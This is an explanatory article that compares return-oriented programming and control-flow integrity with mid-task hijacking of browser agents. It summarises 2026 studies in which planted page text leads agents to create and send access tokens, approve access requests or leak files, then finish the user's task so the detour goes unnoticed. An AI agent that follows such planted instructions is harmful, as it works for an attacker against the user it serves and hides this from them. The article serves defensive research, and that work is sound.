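# Return-oriented programming, mid-task hijacking of browser agents, and control-flow integrity for action chains

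## What decides the next step in a program and in a browser agent

Return-oriented programming (ROP) is an attack on ordinary software. The attacker makes a program run short pieces of its existing code in an order its developers never intended, without adding any new code. The main defence is control-flow integrity (CFI), which checks, while the program runs, that execution follows only routes fixed beforehand.

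A browser agent is an AI model that carries out a user's task by reading web pages and issuing clicks, typing and navigation. These agents face an attack similar in outline to return-oriented programming, called a mid-task hijack. Text that an attacker planted in a web page leads the agent to do something for the attacker, using the same clicks and keystrokes it uses for everything else, and the agent then returns to the user's task and finishes it. Designers of agent defences have already borrowed terms from program security. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its designs as a form of control-flow integrity. Whether such terms suit agents depends on what decides the next step in a program and in an agent.

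### Instructions, calls and return addresses

A compiled program is stored in memory as a row of machine instructions. Each instruction has a numbered address and performs one small operation, such as adding two numbers or copying a value. The processor keeps the address of the next instruction in a slot called the instruction pointer. Usually the pointer moves along the row in order. A jump instruction puts a different address into it, which is how a program repeats a loop or skips the half of an if-statement that doesn't apply.

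Programmers divide their code into functions, blocks that do one job and that the rest of the program can use from many places. For example, a shop's software might have a function at address 800 that turns a date into readable text, and two other parts of the program might use it through call instructions at addresses 100 and 300. (Real instructions vary in length, but this example assumes that each takes up one address.) When the processor reaches the call at 100, it must go to 800 and later come back to 101. The call instruction therefore writes 101, the return address, onto the call stack, a region of memory where the program keeps track of functions that have started but not finished. It then puts 800 into the instruction pointer. The date function ends with a return instruction, which takes the top address off the stack and puts it into the pointer. If the date function itself calls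 another function, a second return address goes on top of the first and comes off before it, which is why the region is called a stack.

The return instruction at the end of the date function never changes. Whether it leads to 101 or 301 depends only on a number in memory.

Burow, Carr and colleagues (2016) sort jumps and calls by where the target address comes from in *Control-Flow Integrity*, a survey of the defence. In a direct jump or call, the target is a constant inside the instruction, so the call at 100 always goes to 800. In an indirect one, the processor looks up the target while the program is running, either in memory or in a register, one of the processor's own small storage slots. Programs need this flexibility because, for example, one part of a program may hand another the address of a function to run later, and the receiving code can't know that address in advance. Burow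 and colleagues point out that a return works like an indirect jump, and *Lockdown* (2014), a paper on an early CFI system, puts it in the same class. Without indirect returns, every function would have to carry a list of all its possible callers and work out which one to go back to.

An attacker can't easily redirect a direct jump, because its target is part of the code, and operating systems normally mark code as memory that the program may run but not overwrite. The call stack can't have that protection because the program writes to it at every call. The stack also holds functions' working variables, which may include text that has just arrived from outside. In C and C++, which leave memory management to the programmer, a careless program can copy text into a space too short for it and overwrite a return address beyond the end. Compilers pair each call with a return by convention, but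 hardware usually did not enforce the pairing, as Burow and colleagues noted in 2016. ROP exploits the fact that the return instruction goes to whatever address it finds on the stack, which at the machine level can be any executable address in the program's memory.

Outside data can also have a more limited effect on what runs. A short program in the same survey reads a number from its input and runs one function if the number is nonzero and another if it is zero. The input determines which function runs, but only from two options that the programmer wrote, whereas a corrupted return address can point anywhere in memory.

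### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to look up an order on a shop's website and enter the delivery date in a calendar.

*Browser use tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for browsing with its Claude models, splits the work between the model, which chooses actions, and an application written by a developer, which carries them out. The model never controls the browser directly. The application sends it the user's request and a set of available actions, 27 by default, with names such as `navigate`, `read_page`, `left_click` and `type`. The model replies with one or more of these actions, and the application carries them out in order and sends back the results. For `read_page`, the result is a text list of the links, buttons and boxes on the page, each with a short reference that the model can use to click on it later. The model then either requests more actions or,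 when it has nothing left to do, writes its answer to the user.

Other developers' loops look much the same. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes five steps, the last of which is to repeat until the model returns no more actions. In Google's *Computer use*, a single request gives the model the user's prompt and a screenshot of the current screen. Finished products vary more. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven early in 2026, including ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini and Perplexity's Comet. The most restricted products gave the model only limited information about a page, in a fixed format. Most of the least restricted appeared to operate the browser as a person would.

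For the shop order, a plausible action chain (the ordered sequence of actions an agent takes during one task) runs like this:

1. Navigate to the shop's site and read the page.
2. Click the link to the user's orders and read the list.
3. Click the order and read its page, which shows the delivery date.
4. Navigate to the calendar and read the page.
5. Click to open a new event.
6. Type a title and the date.
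7. Click to save.

Nobody wrote this list before the run. The model chose step 2 after it had the result of step 1, and on a shop with a different layout it would have chosen something else. It can send a few actions as one batch, such as a click, some typing and a press of the Enter key, but then it typically checks the screen again. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, compare an agent's workflow to the code of a traditional program and ask who defines it. In some systems, a developer fixes the sequence in advance. In the most flexible ones, the model decides the sequence during the run. Most agents that operate a screen work this way. According to Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, a single model repeatedly observes, reasons and picks the next action.

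### How page text reaches the next action

The agent has no instruction pointer. What the model does next depends on its context, meaning everything the application sends it at that turn.

Sample code in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the companion documentation for controlling a whole desktop, keeps one list of messages that starts with the user's request. The code appends each reply from the model, then each batch of tool results, and sends the whole list back to the model at every turn. The results are in a message whose role is "user", the same role as the original request. A label inside that message marks them as tool output, so the text's origin is still recorded, but the model takes in the label and the text together. By step 4 of the shop task, the context holds one sentence from the user and several pages' worth of text from the shop's site, some of which other people may have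 written.

Much of this influence is what the user wants, because an agent that ignored everything it read on the web could not look up an order. If the order page lists two parcels with two dates, the agent should open both. If the shop has moved its order history behind a new menu, the agent has to follow that menu. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several American universities, notes that following a link, or learning from a page how to use a service, already involves a kind of instruction-following from data.

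Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues named the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues showed that the attacker could be someone with no access to the conversation, whose text the system fetched by itself, and demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion tools. They drew the comparison with software attacks in the same paper, arguing that when a model retrieves outside text, processing that text is analogous to executing arbitrary code.

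The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the term "agent hijacking" when the victim is an agent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* treats it as the newest form of a very old problem, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Processors partly address this problem by letting an operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both, so that text from outside can't simply run as code. Language models have no equivalent protection. They process trusted and untrusted text as one stream of tokens (word-sized fragments), and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have kept getting past the markers that developers put around untrusted text.

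Anthropic tells developers that Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content even when they conflict with the developer's own, despite training against it and a second layer of classifiers that scan what the browser returns. OpenAI warns, "Page content can influence the model." "Influence" is a fair word because planted text makes some next actions more likely, whereas an overwritten return address determines where the program goes next. The same agent on the same page may follow the planted text on one run and ignore it on another.

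In the shop example, suppose one of the pages from steps 1 to 3 contains planted instructions and the agent follows them. After step 3, it opens the user's account settings, changes one setting (say, the one for the shop's newsletter) and then continues with step 4. The date still ends up in the calendar as requested, so a user who checks only the calendar will find nothing wrong. The visit to the settings page is a detour, a stretch of the action chain that serves the attacker, between two stretches that serve the user. Like most of the rest of the chain, it consists of clicking and reading.

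### Control flow and data flow

The detour changed which steps the agent took. Planted text could instead leave all seven steps unchanged but get the agent to type the wrong date.

The two are usually called control flow and data flow. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines them most clearly for agents. Control flow is which operations run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is which values go into each operation, which values the conditions test, and where those values came from. By these definitions, the newsletter detour is an attack on control flow and the wrong date is an attack on data flow.

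An agent can be protected against planted text that changes its sequence of actions and still be exposed to text that changes the content of those actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine an assistant that a user has told to send the day's schedule to the user's boss. Before it reads anything, the assistant commits to two operations, reading today's calendar and sending an email to the boss's address. Planted text in a calendar entry can't add a third operation or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email in any way.

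Conditional instructions are harder to classify. Suppose the user adds that if the parcel is due on a weekend, the agent should also invite a neighbour to the calendar event. A false date on the shop's page can now change which operations run. Foerster and colleagues still count this as data flow, because the false value only selects between branches that already existed. Zingrillo and colleagues draw the line in the same place. They say an attack breaks control-flow integrity when the agent does something absent from the plan derived from the user's request, and breaks data-flow integrity when untrusted data picks the branch or fills in a critical value. This is like the milder case in the short C program, where the input chose between two functions that the programmer had supplied. However, the definition presupposes a plan, and the agent in the shop example never made one, so its actions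 can only be compared with the sentence the user typed.

Agents that work through a screen pose a further difficulty because the same command can have very different effects. An operation such as "send email" means roughly the same thing wherever it appears, but Foerster and colleagues observe that a click can log a user in, delete data or lead to a malicious site, depending on its coordinates. The newsletter detour is hard to see in a list of bare commands, since it only adds a few clicks and page reads, with different targets, to a chain already full of them. Because a target is a value, one could even classify the whole hijack as a change in data flow. A list of effects ("open the order", "change an account setting") plainly shows a step that the user never asked for. This is the description that matters to the user, but it is harder to get because a click command doesn't specify what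 it will do. Return addresses have a little of the same ambiguity. A return address sits on the stack as a number among the program's variables, and it becomes control flow when a return instruction reads it.

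## Return-oriented programming and the control-flow checks built against it

An attacker who overwrites a return address decides where the program goes next, but this achieves little unless there is useful code at the new address. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007), which introduced return-oriented programming (ROP), describes two separate tasks for the attacker, who must divert the program from its normal course and then make it do something in particular. ROP grew out of a long contest over what code a diverted program could run.

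### From injected code to borrowed code

In the oldest form of the attack, the attacker supplied machine code in the input that overflowed the stack. The input also included a false return address that pointed to this code. When the function returned, the processor ran the code with all the program's permissions.

Defenders responded by making the stack non-executable, and then adopted the general rule that memory may be writable or executable but not both. Researchers write this rule as W⊕X, and Microsoft calls its version Data Execution Prevention. AMD and Intel added support for the rule to their processors, and Windows has used that support since Windows XP Service Pack 2. An attacker can still write instructions into memory and point a return address at them, but the processor raises an error instead of running them.

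The rule does not stop an attacker from overwriting a return address. Attackers adapted (Tharwani, 2026, *A technical deep dive into Intel CET Implementation in Linux*, conference slides) by pointing return addresses at the program's own code, which has to be executable. Solar Designer, a pseudonymous security researcher, published the idea in 1997. The usual target was libc, the standard C library, because nearly every Unix program loads it and it contains functions useful to an attacker, such as one that starts other programs. By placing more values on the stack, the attacker could pass arguments to these functions and run several in a row.

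Shacham described two reasons defenders had for thinking this "return-into-libc" attack weaker than injected code, and showed that both were wrong. Defenders thought the attack allowed only a straight sequence of function calls, with no loops or if-statements. They also thought it depended on which functions the library contained, so the library's maintainers might be able to block it by removing the dangerous ones.

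### How gadgets add up to a program

Shacham's attack calls no functions at all. It uses much smaller pieces of existing code, often only two or three instructions long, each ending in a return instruction. The usual name for such a piece is a gadget. (Shacham gave that name to a slightly larger unit, the group of stack values that strings several pieces together into one operation. *Control Flow Integrity Checking*, a 2025 textbook chapter, uses it for the piece of code itself, which is now the common meaning.)

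Suppose that three unrelated functions in a program happen to end with the following pieces:

- LOAD takes the top number off the stack, puts it in a register and returns.
- DOUBLE doubles the number in that register and returns.
- SAVE copies the number from the register to a place in memory and returns.

The attacker overflows the stack so that it holds, from the top down, the location of LOAD, the number 5, the location of DOUBLE and the location of SAVE. The run then goes like this:

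1. The current function finishes. Its return instruction takes the location of LOAD off the stack, and the processor goes there.
2. LOAD takes the 5 off the stack. Its return instruction takes the next value, the location of DOUBLE.
3. DOUBLE turns the 5 into 10. Its return instruction takes the location of SAVE.
4. SAVE writes 10 into memory.

The program has now doubled a number and stored the result, although no developer wrote those steps in that order and the attacker added no instructions. The attacker's program is the list of values on the stack. In *Return-Oriented Rootkits*, Hund, Holz and Freiling (2009) explain that the stack pointer, the register that holds the address of the top of the stack, takes over the role of the instruction pointer. Each return moves the stack pointer along by one entry and so fetches the next step. A gadget that moves the stack pointer elsewhere in the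 list acts as a jump. If the size of the move depends on a comparison, the attacker has an if-statement, and a move backwards makes a loop.

The attack depends on finding usable instruction sequences in an ordinary program. Shacham searched the version of libc in Fedora Core 4, a Linux release, and found thousands, many of them unintended. On x86, the processor family in most PCs, instructions vary in length and nothing separates one from the next. Shacham compares this to English without spaces, in which a reader can find "head" in the middle of "the address". A processor that starts reading one byte late may decode a different but valid set of instructions. Because an attack can use these fragments, removing functions from the library doesn't help much against it.

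Shacham built gadgets from the sequences in this one library to move data, do arithmetic and logic, jump conditionally and make requests to the operating system. Together the gadgets are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory. W⊕X therefore doesn't limit what an attacker's instructions can compute, even though it restricts where they come from.

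Shacham proposed the general version of this claim as a thesis, that any sufficiently large body of x86 code will contain enough sequences, with strong evidence from one library. In *Return-Oriented Programming*, which combines Shacham's paper with a later one, Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues (2012) also built a Turing-complete set of gadgets on SPARC. This was a harder test because SPARC instructions all have the same length and start at regular positions, so there are no accidental ones to find. Other researchers extended the attack to four more processor families. Hund and colleagues automated the search and found enough sequences for arbitrary programs on all ten Windows machines they tested. Programs made this way are slow. The Hund team's return-oriented sorting routine took about 22 seconds, compared with 0.16 seconds for the same routine in C. This matters little for most attacks,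 which involve very little computing.

Roemer and colleagues acknowledge that attackers had been reusing code since 1997, and that by 2005 Sebastian Krahmer was using short sequences alone. The new result was that an attacker could compute anything without injecting code. Most attackers don't need that much. On an ordinary system, a short chain of borrowed code can call the operating system to make some memory executable again, and the attacker can then run injected code. A fully return-oriented attack matters in practice where memory permissions can't change, as on the iPhone and on one model of voting machine that researchers attacked in 2009.

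### Returning to normal execution

In the example, SAVE also ends in a return instruction, which uses the next value on the stack as the address to jump to. If the attacker didn't put an address there, the processor jumps to a more or less arbitrary one and the program probably crashes.

Roemer and colleagues define ROP as a technique for inducing arbitrary behaviour, without injecting code, in a program whose control flow the attacker has diverted. The definition doesn't require the program to return to its own work afterwards, and the attacker may not care whether it does. For example, an attacker who wants a command prompt on the victim's computer has no further use for the original program once the prompt is open.

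Returning to the program's normal execution takes extra preparation, because the attack has moved the stack pointer and may have overwritten values the program still needed. Hund and colleagues did this for their rootkit, malicious software that runs without the user noticing. They wrote a Windows driver with a deliberate flaw and used it to start a chain made entirely of existing code from the kernel, the core of the operating system. The chain removed one program from the internal list Windows uses to show what is running, so the program no longer appeared in the Task Manager but kept running. The chain then restored the stack pointer and jumped back into the driver, which carried on as normal. Windows had kept a copy of the pointer's original value, which made it easier to restore.

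A rootkit has a particular reason to return to normal execution, because a kernel crash takes down the whole computer and would defeat the purpose of hiding. Even so, their toolkit made this return optional. They built a small language for writing return-oriented programs, with special commands for restoring the stack pointer when an attacker wants the original code to continue, but a chain without these commands is still return-oriented programming.

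### Checking every transition against a graph

Control-flow integrity is older than the name "return-oriented programming". Abadi, Budiu and colleagues proposed it in *Control-Flow Integrity: Principles, Implementations, and Applications* (2005), when return-into-libc was the main form of code reuse. They were dissatisfied with defences that depended on a secret, such as the random addresses where code was loaded, because secrets can leak and a persistent attacker can guess them. They wanted a guarantee that would hold even if the attacker could read and change all of the program's data.

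Control-flow integrity uses a control-flow graph, G = (V, E). V is the set of steps in the program, which can be single instructions, and E is the set of pairs (u, v) for which the program may go directly from u to v. If a run passes through the steps v₀, v₁, …, vₙ, control-flow integrity requires that (vᵢ, vᵢ₊₁) belongs to E for every i from 0 to n − 1.

In the shop software from the earlier example, instructions at addresses 100 and 300 call a date function that starts at 800. Suppose the function's return instruction is at 820. The graph then contains the transitions (100, 800) and (300, 800) for the calls, (820, 101) and (820, 301) for the returns, and no other transitions from 820.

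A tool has to draw this graph before the program runs, using the source code, the compiled program or a record of past runs. Abadi and colleagues used the compiled program. If their tool couldn't determine where an indirect call would lead, it allowed the call to reach any function whose address the program uses anywhere.

Most transitions, including direct jumps and calls, have a fixed destination, so a tool can compare them with the graph once, in advance. For indirect calls, jumps and returns, Abadi and colleagues' tool rewrites the program, adding a label (a distinctive bit pattern) at each permitted destination and a short check before each indirect transition. In the shop software, addresses 101 and 301 would carry the same label, and the check at 820 would test for it. If an attacker has replaced the return address with the location of LOAD, that location lacks the label, so the check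 stops the program before the first gadget runs.

Abadi and colleagues proved that this works for a simplified model of a processor, in which the attacker can change any data in memory between any two instructions. They showed that every step of a run is either such a change, which leaves the instruction pointer where it was, or a normal step to a successor that the graph permits. They didn't extend the proof to the real x86 processor, which had no complete formal description at the time. They also tried the tool on 18 test programs with overflow flaws, and none of the attacks succeeded.

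They also examined well-known attacks by hand and concluded that CFI would have stopped nearly all of them. The exceptions were the Nimda worm and a few similar attacks, which exploited programs that misread text, such as a web address, and launched the wrong application. Those programs never left their control-flow graphs. CFI isn't designed to stop such attacks, or data-only attacks, which change values but still follow a permitted sequence of operations.

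### Returns and the shadow stack

Calls and jumps are the graph's forward edges, which take the program to a new piece of work, and returns are its backward edges, which take it back to an earlier one. The check described so far is much weaker for returns.

Suppose that in the shop software, the code after the call at 100 prints a delivery date on a receipt, and the code after the call at 300 records a refund. A customer asks for a receipt, so the program calls the date function from 100 and should return to 101. During the call, an attacker overwrites the return address with 301. The check at 820 finds the right label at 301, because the function also returns there when called from 300. The program then records a refund that nobody requested. The transitions from 100 to 800 and from 820 to 301 are both in the graph, but no legitimate run would contain one followed by the other. The check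 misses this because it examines one transition at a time and keeps no record of where the call came from.

Abadi and colleagues mention that a tool can fix this within the graph by giving each caller its own copy of the date function, so that each copy has only one place to return to. Doing this for every function would mean copying each one into every place that uses it, and it still wouldn't work for functions that call themselves.

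A shadow stack solves the problem with a second, protected copy of the return addresses. When the program makes the call at 100, the processor writes 101 on both stacks. The attacker changes the ordinary copy to 301. At 820, the processor takes the top address off each stack, finds 301 on one and 101 on the other, and stops the program. Nested calls still work, because the two stacks grow and shrink together. Abadi and colleagues' simpler version ignored the ordinary copy and always returned to the address on the protected stack.

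With a shadow stack, the permitted destination of a return depends on what the program has done so far in that run, not on the control-flow graph. Only the rule that a return must match the most recent unfinished call is fixed in advance.

The protection only works if the attacker can't write to the second stack. Abadi and colleagues put it in a separate memory segment and relied on their forward-edge checks to ensure that only the code for handling calls and returns touched it. Recent processors keep it in memory that ordinary instructions can't change. Both designs need separate checks on forward edges, because the second stack can't detect an indirect call that an attacker has redirected to the wrong function. The processor records the return address for that call as usual, so the two stacks match when the function finishes.

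Attackers have used this gap too. Roemer and colleagues recount that several early defences detected ROP by its unusual use of return instructions, and that a variant without returns defeated them. In jump-oriented programming, for example, the gadgets end in indirect jumps or calls.

### Coarse and fine graphs

Ideally, CFI gives every indirect transition its own exact list of destinations. Such a list is hard to produce because a program may pass a function's address through many parts of its code before using it, and in general no tool can work out every place the address could end up. If the list omits a legitimate destination, the check can stop a program that is doing nothing wrong. Much commercial software also comes without its source code, which makes the analysis harder. Designers therefore merged many labels into a few, which made the checks faster and less strict.

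Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2014) examined the consequences in *Out Of Control*. They compared the original proposal in its loosest form, with a single label, to two newer systems called bin-CFI and CCFIR, which used two and three. The effect on the shop software's date function, after a call from address 100, would be roughly this:

| Check on the return | Where the function can go |
|---|---|
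| None | Any executable address |
| One label for everything | The instruction after any call, or the start of any function whose address the program uses |
| Separate labels for calls and returns | The instruction after any call |
| Exact graph | 101 or 301 |
| Shadow stack | 101 |

In 2005, Abadi and colleagues expected even one or two labels to provide significant protection, because they prevent the jumps into the middle of functions that some attacks require. The protection looks impressive by a simple count, since Göktaş and colleagues cite an estimate that CFI rules out more than 98% of the places in a program's code where an attacker could otherwise redirect execution.

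The remaining 2% was enough for Göktaş and colleagues to build a working attack on Internet Explorer 8 that stayed within the rules of CCFIR, the strictest of the three systems. They worked from a deliberately conservative model of those rules and did not run the attack against CCFIR itself. They also found plenty of suitable code in other popular programs, including Firefox and Microsoft Office. The percentage of blocked destinations is therefore a poor measure of safety, because an attacker needs only a few useful destinations that remain unblocked.

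Göktaş and colleagues accepted that even loose versions of CFI make attacks harder, and recommended adding a runtime check that each function returns to its caller. They pointed out that even an exact graph has the two-caller problem, so more precision alone would not have made returns safe.

### What the checks cost and where they run

On a set of computation-heavy benchmark programs, Abadi and colleagues' first version made programs 16% slower on average, with slowdowns ranging from zero to 45%. Adding the shadow stack raised the average to 21%. This was a large improvement on earlier protected shadow stacks in software, which had reported overheads of 729% to 1,900%, but many software makers still wouldn't accept the slowdown. Nine years later, Göktaş and colleagues named performance overhead as one of the two main obstacles to using CFI, along with the need for source code or debugging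 information.

Hardware has since removed most of the overhead of checking returns. In 2005, Abadi and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect processor support in the near future. Intel has included shadow stacks in its processors since the 11th generation, and AMD since Zen 3. *Control Flow Integrity Checking* describes similar features for Arm and RISC-V processors. IBM's Power10 instead computes a cryptographic hash of the return address at the call, stores it, and checks it just before the return.

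Hardware checks are much less precise for forward edges. Intel, Arm and RISC-V processors have "landing pad" instructions, which only mark valid targets for indirect jumps and calls. On Intel's processors, an indirect jump to any landing pad passes the check, even if the program would never normally make that jump. This is close to the single-label scheme, but only for forward edges.

Compilers can add further checks on calls. With Microsoft's Control Flow Guard, the compiler builds a map of the addresses where valid functions start, and the program checks the map before each indirect call. Clang, a compiler for C and C++, can add a narrower check that the destination function's type matches the type used in the call. Android has used Clang's checks for years.

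On Linux, programs may not use shadow stacks even when the processor supports them. The kernel has supported shadow stacks for ordinary programs on x86 since version 6.6. The GNU C Library, which most Linux programs depend on, added support in version 2.39, but its developers left the feature off by default, as Phoronix reported in *Glibc Updated For Recent Linux CET Shadow Stack Support*. In July 2026, Fedora developers proposed turning it on in the Fedora Project's *Enable Shadow Stack by Default on x86_64* (2026). The proposal describes the effect on performance as "no measurable impact on typical workloads" but gives no benchmark figures. Most of Fedora's software was already compatible because Fedora had compiled it with the necessary option since 2018.

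The feature was still delayed until Fedora 46, as Fikar (2026) reported on the Czech site Root.cz in *Shadow Stack bude až ve Fedoře 46*. Fedora 45 came out on 3 November, according to Linuxiac's *Fedora Linux 45 Officially Released, This Is What’s New* (2026). Other Linux projects are at a similar stage. In September 2026, Moeini submitted a patch to add shadow stacks to musl, a smaller alternative to the GNU library, and a proposal on Python's developer forum, *Add x86_64 Shadow Stack support for Linux*, would make Python add-ons compatible with them.

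In the Fedora proposal, the system turns on the shadow stack only if the program and every library it loads at startup are marked as compatible. A single unmarked library turns the protection off for the whole program without a warning. The program still runs normally, so a user would have to check its status in the kernel's records to notice.

Firefox and Chrome were still incompatible with shadow stacks in July. Both contain just-in-time compilers, which produce new machine code while the browser is running to speed up web pages, and the developers of those compilers have to adapt them first. This leaves two of the programs most exposed to untrusted content without the protection on Fedora. Code generated this way can also be a problem for other control-flow checks. MITRE, an American non-profit, notes under *Control Flow Integrity* in its public catalogue of defensive techniques that such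 code may need special handling or weaker checks.

### Four conditions for control-flow integrity

Abadi and colleagues write that "assumptions are often vulnerabilities," and they list the ones their design depends on. The labels must not occur anywhere else in the code, the program must not be able to change its own code while running, and it must not be able to run data as code. CFI therefore needs W⊕X and doesn't replace it. These requirements are specific to machine code, and some other properties of machine code are too familiar to need listing. More generally, CFI relies on four conditions.

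**The graph comes from a trusted source.** The developers finish the program before the attacker's input arrives, and the tool draws the graph from the program alone. If the input could add a transition to the graph, the attacker's route would pass the check. This condition is harder to meet when a program generates code while running, because some of the steps don't exist yet when the tool draws the graph. Abadi and colleagues argued that most software is more static than it seems. Even the Apache web server, which can load many optional modules, reads the list of them from its configuration files before it starts.

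**The attacker cannot alter the check.** This covers the instructions that perform the check, any records they use, such as the shadow stack, and the value being checked. If a check read a return address from ordinary memory and the return instruction then read it again, an attacker could change it between the two reads. Abadi and colleagues' tool avoids this by copying the address into a register, checking it there and jumping to the address in that register.

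**The check covers every transition.** A single unchecked indirect jump is enough for an attacker to leave the control-flow graph and possibly skip later checks. Many earlier monitors watched only a program's requests to the operating system, so they missed what happened in between. Abadi and colleagues added a final stage that inspects the rewritten program for missing checks. The guarantee then depends on this fairly simple inspection, so an error in the much more complicated rewriting can't silently undermine it.

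**The labels in the graph identify what each step does.** In a graph of machine code, a step is an instruction at a fixed address, and an instruction that adds two numbers does so every time. The path of a run therefore shows which operations took place, though not on which values. On x86, the same bytes can form different instructions depending on where the processor starts reading, which is how Shacham found so many accidental sequences. CFI helps keep each step's operation fixed by preventing the processor from starting in the wrong place. Abadi and colleagues also rely on fixed operations to enforce finer rules. They can list every point at which a program makes a request to the operating system and restrict that request, for example by banning writes to certain files. If a step's effect varied with the circumstances, a run could follow the graph exactly and an observer still wouldn't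 know what the program had done.

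## How a browser agent is diverted mid-task and then resumes

The newsletter detour in the shop example was an invented mid-task hijack. In 2026, researchers began measuring how often agents actually do something for an attacker and then finish the user's task, and how often users would see any sign of the detour.

The detours in these studies are more serious than changing a newsletter setting. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), for instance, a browser agent is given a task that only involves reading. Text on a page leads it to a second site, where it approves an access request that is not part of its task. The request resembles the ones people see when one app asks to use their account in another. Such permission usually stays in force after the agent has finished.

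### Defining a successful hijack

*WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a mid-task hijack as a round trip between two areas of a simulated website. The user area contains everything the user's task requires, and the restricted area contains what the attacker wants. A single two-way link joins them.

In one test, the user area is a travel-booking site and the restricted area is a simplified copy of GitLab, a site where programmers store code. The user wants to know the title of a page deep inside the travel site. The attacker wants the agent to create an access token for a code repository and send it to an outside web address. The hijack succeeds if the agent starts on the travel site, crosses into GitLab, creates and sends the token, then returns to the travel site and answers the user's question.

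In slightly simplified notation, let v₀, v₁, …, vₙ be the pages the agent visits, U the user area and R the restricted area. The run is a successful hijack if there are steps i < j < k for which all of the following hold:

- The pages v₀, …, vᵢ all belong to U.
- At least one of the pages vᵢ, …, vⱼ belongs to R, and the agent completes the attacker's goal during this stretch.
- The pages vⱼ, …, vₖ all belong to U.
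- The agent completes the user's goal in the run as a whole.

The stretch from i to j is the detour. The last condition excludes runs in which the agent completes the attacker's goal but then gives up or gets lost. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the ordinary attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completes the attacker's goal. They also report utility under attack, the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task.

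The definition works well in a test because the two areas don't overlap, so any visit to R is a sign that something has gone wrong. On real websites, the areas usually do overlap. The shop's account settings would count as restricted for a user who only wants a delivery date, but another user might ask the agent to change an address there.

### What Liu and colleagues tested

In their web tasks, the answer was six, eight or ten clicks from the starting page, and each page had two onward links. The agent had to reach the answer by clicking links and could not search or type in an address, so nearly every action loaded a new page of untrusted text, and the researchers could control how many such pages the agent read.

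The attacker's goals came from existing benchmarks, with 24 set in GitLab and 18 in the discussion site Reddit. In another 20 tasks, the agent had to look through folders of files, and the attacker wanted it to find a sensitive file and email out the contents. The main model tested was DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a Chinese model from September 2025 with downloadable weights.

The attacker in these tests could plant text on up to three pages of the user area and knew how that area was laid out. They didn't know the user's exact question or what the restricted area looked like, and they couldn't tamper with the model or the developer's instructions to it. This is still a fairly strong position, because few attackers can write on several pages that an agent will visit during one task. Liu and colleagues accept that the attack may work less well when the attacker can't plant text on several pages.

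The researchers also simplified the steps needed to reach the attacker's goals, so that an agent wouldn't look safe merely because it lacked the skill to create a token. This is reasonable for testing whether the agent will go along with the attacker, but it probably makes the attacker's success rates higher than they would be on the real GitLab.

A preliminary experiment, run before the full attack was built, tested whether agents would return to their original task after a detour. It used one simple planted instruction, with 50 runs for each combination of task length and detour length. Some agents took detours of one or several steps and then resumed the task. Longer detours succeeded less often.

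### How often the agent served both sides

For the main comparison, Liu and colleagues ran the agent three times on each of the 42 web tasks under each attack, or 126 runs per attack at each task length. They checked both goals in every run.

| Task length | Attack | Both goals | Attacker's goal only | User's goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | WebTrap | 47.6% | 9.5% | 33.3% | 9.5% |
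| Long | Best earlier attack | 17.5% | 8.7% | 34.1% | 39.7% |
| Medium | WebTrap | 23.8% | 26.2% | 25.4% | 24.6% |
| Medium | Best earlier attack | 7.9% | 6.3% | 63.5% | 22.2% |

On long tasks, the agent met both goals in 47.6% of runs under WebTrap and 17.5% under the best earlier attack, even though the earlier attack had access to the user's exact task. Under the earlier attack, the agent also met neither goal in about 40% of runs, which gives the user some reason to investigate.

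After a hijack, the agent was much less likely to finish the user's task if that task was medium-length rather than long. On long tasks, it completed the attacker's goal in 72 runs and also finished the user's task in 60 of them, compared with 63 and 30 on medium tasks. Without an attack, the agent completed 40 of the 42 tasks at either length, which doesn't fit well with Liu and colleagues' suggestion that it was worse at medium tasks to begin with. The reason for the difference is unclear.

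The samples are too small for differences of a few percentage points to mean much. For the 42 long tasks, the 95% confidence interval for WebTrap's attack success rate runs from 56% to 83%. Repeating each task three times helps less than tripling the number of tasks would, because the three runs share the same pages and goals.

On the file tasks, the agent leaked the sensitive file in 25% of single runs, while none of the earlier attacks succeeded. The hijack was also much easier to notice there, because the agent finished only 40% of the users' tasks, compared with 95% without an attack.

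Hijacked runs on the web tasks averaged 16.6 steps, compared with 9.9 for unaffected runs, as one would expect if the agent did the attacker's work on top of the user's. This comparison uses a looser definition of "hijacked", though. A second model read each run and counted it as hijacked if any step looked compromised, so the 16.6 average includes runs in which the agent started the detour but never finished it. About 90% of the WebTrap runs were counted as hijacked, so the 9.9 average comes from only about 13 runs.

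Attack success also rose with task length. When the agent had one try at each GitLab task, it completed the attacker's goal in 50% of the short tasks, 58.3% of the medium ones and 66.7% of the long ones. To find out why, Liu and colleagues gave the agent partial histories of file tasks, some on the right path and some on a wrong one. They measured how likely it was to continue in the same direction and whether it could tell if the path so far was correct.

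The deeper the agent was in the folders, the more likely it was to keep going, whether or not it was on the right path. It also got better at recognising wrong paths, perhaps because file names become more specific further down, but it became more likely to call a correct path wrong. Liu and colleagues think this combination of growing doubt and persistence makes agents easier to steer late in a task. That is plausible, but a longer task also gives the agent more planted text to read and more chances to follow it.

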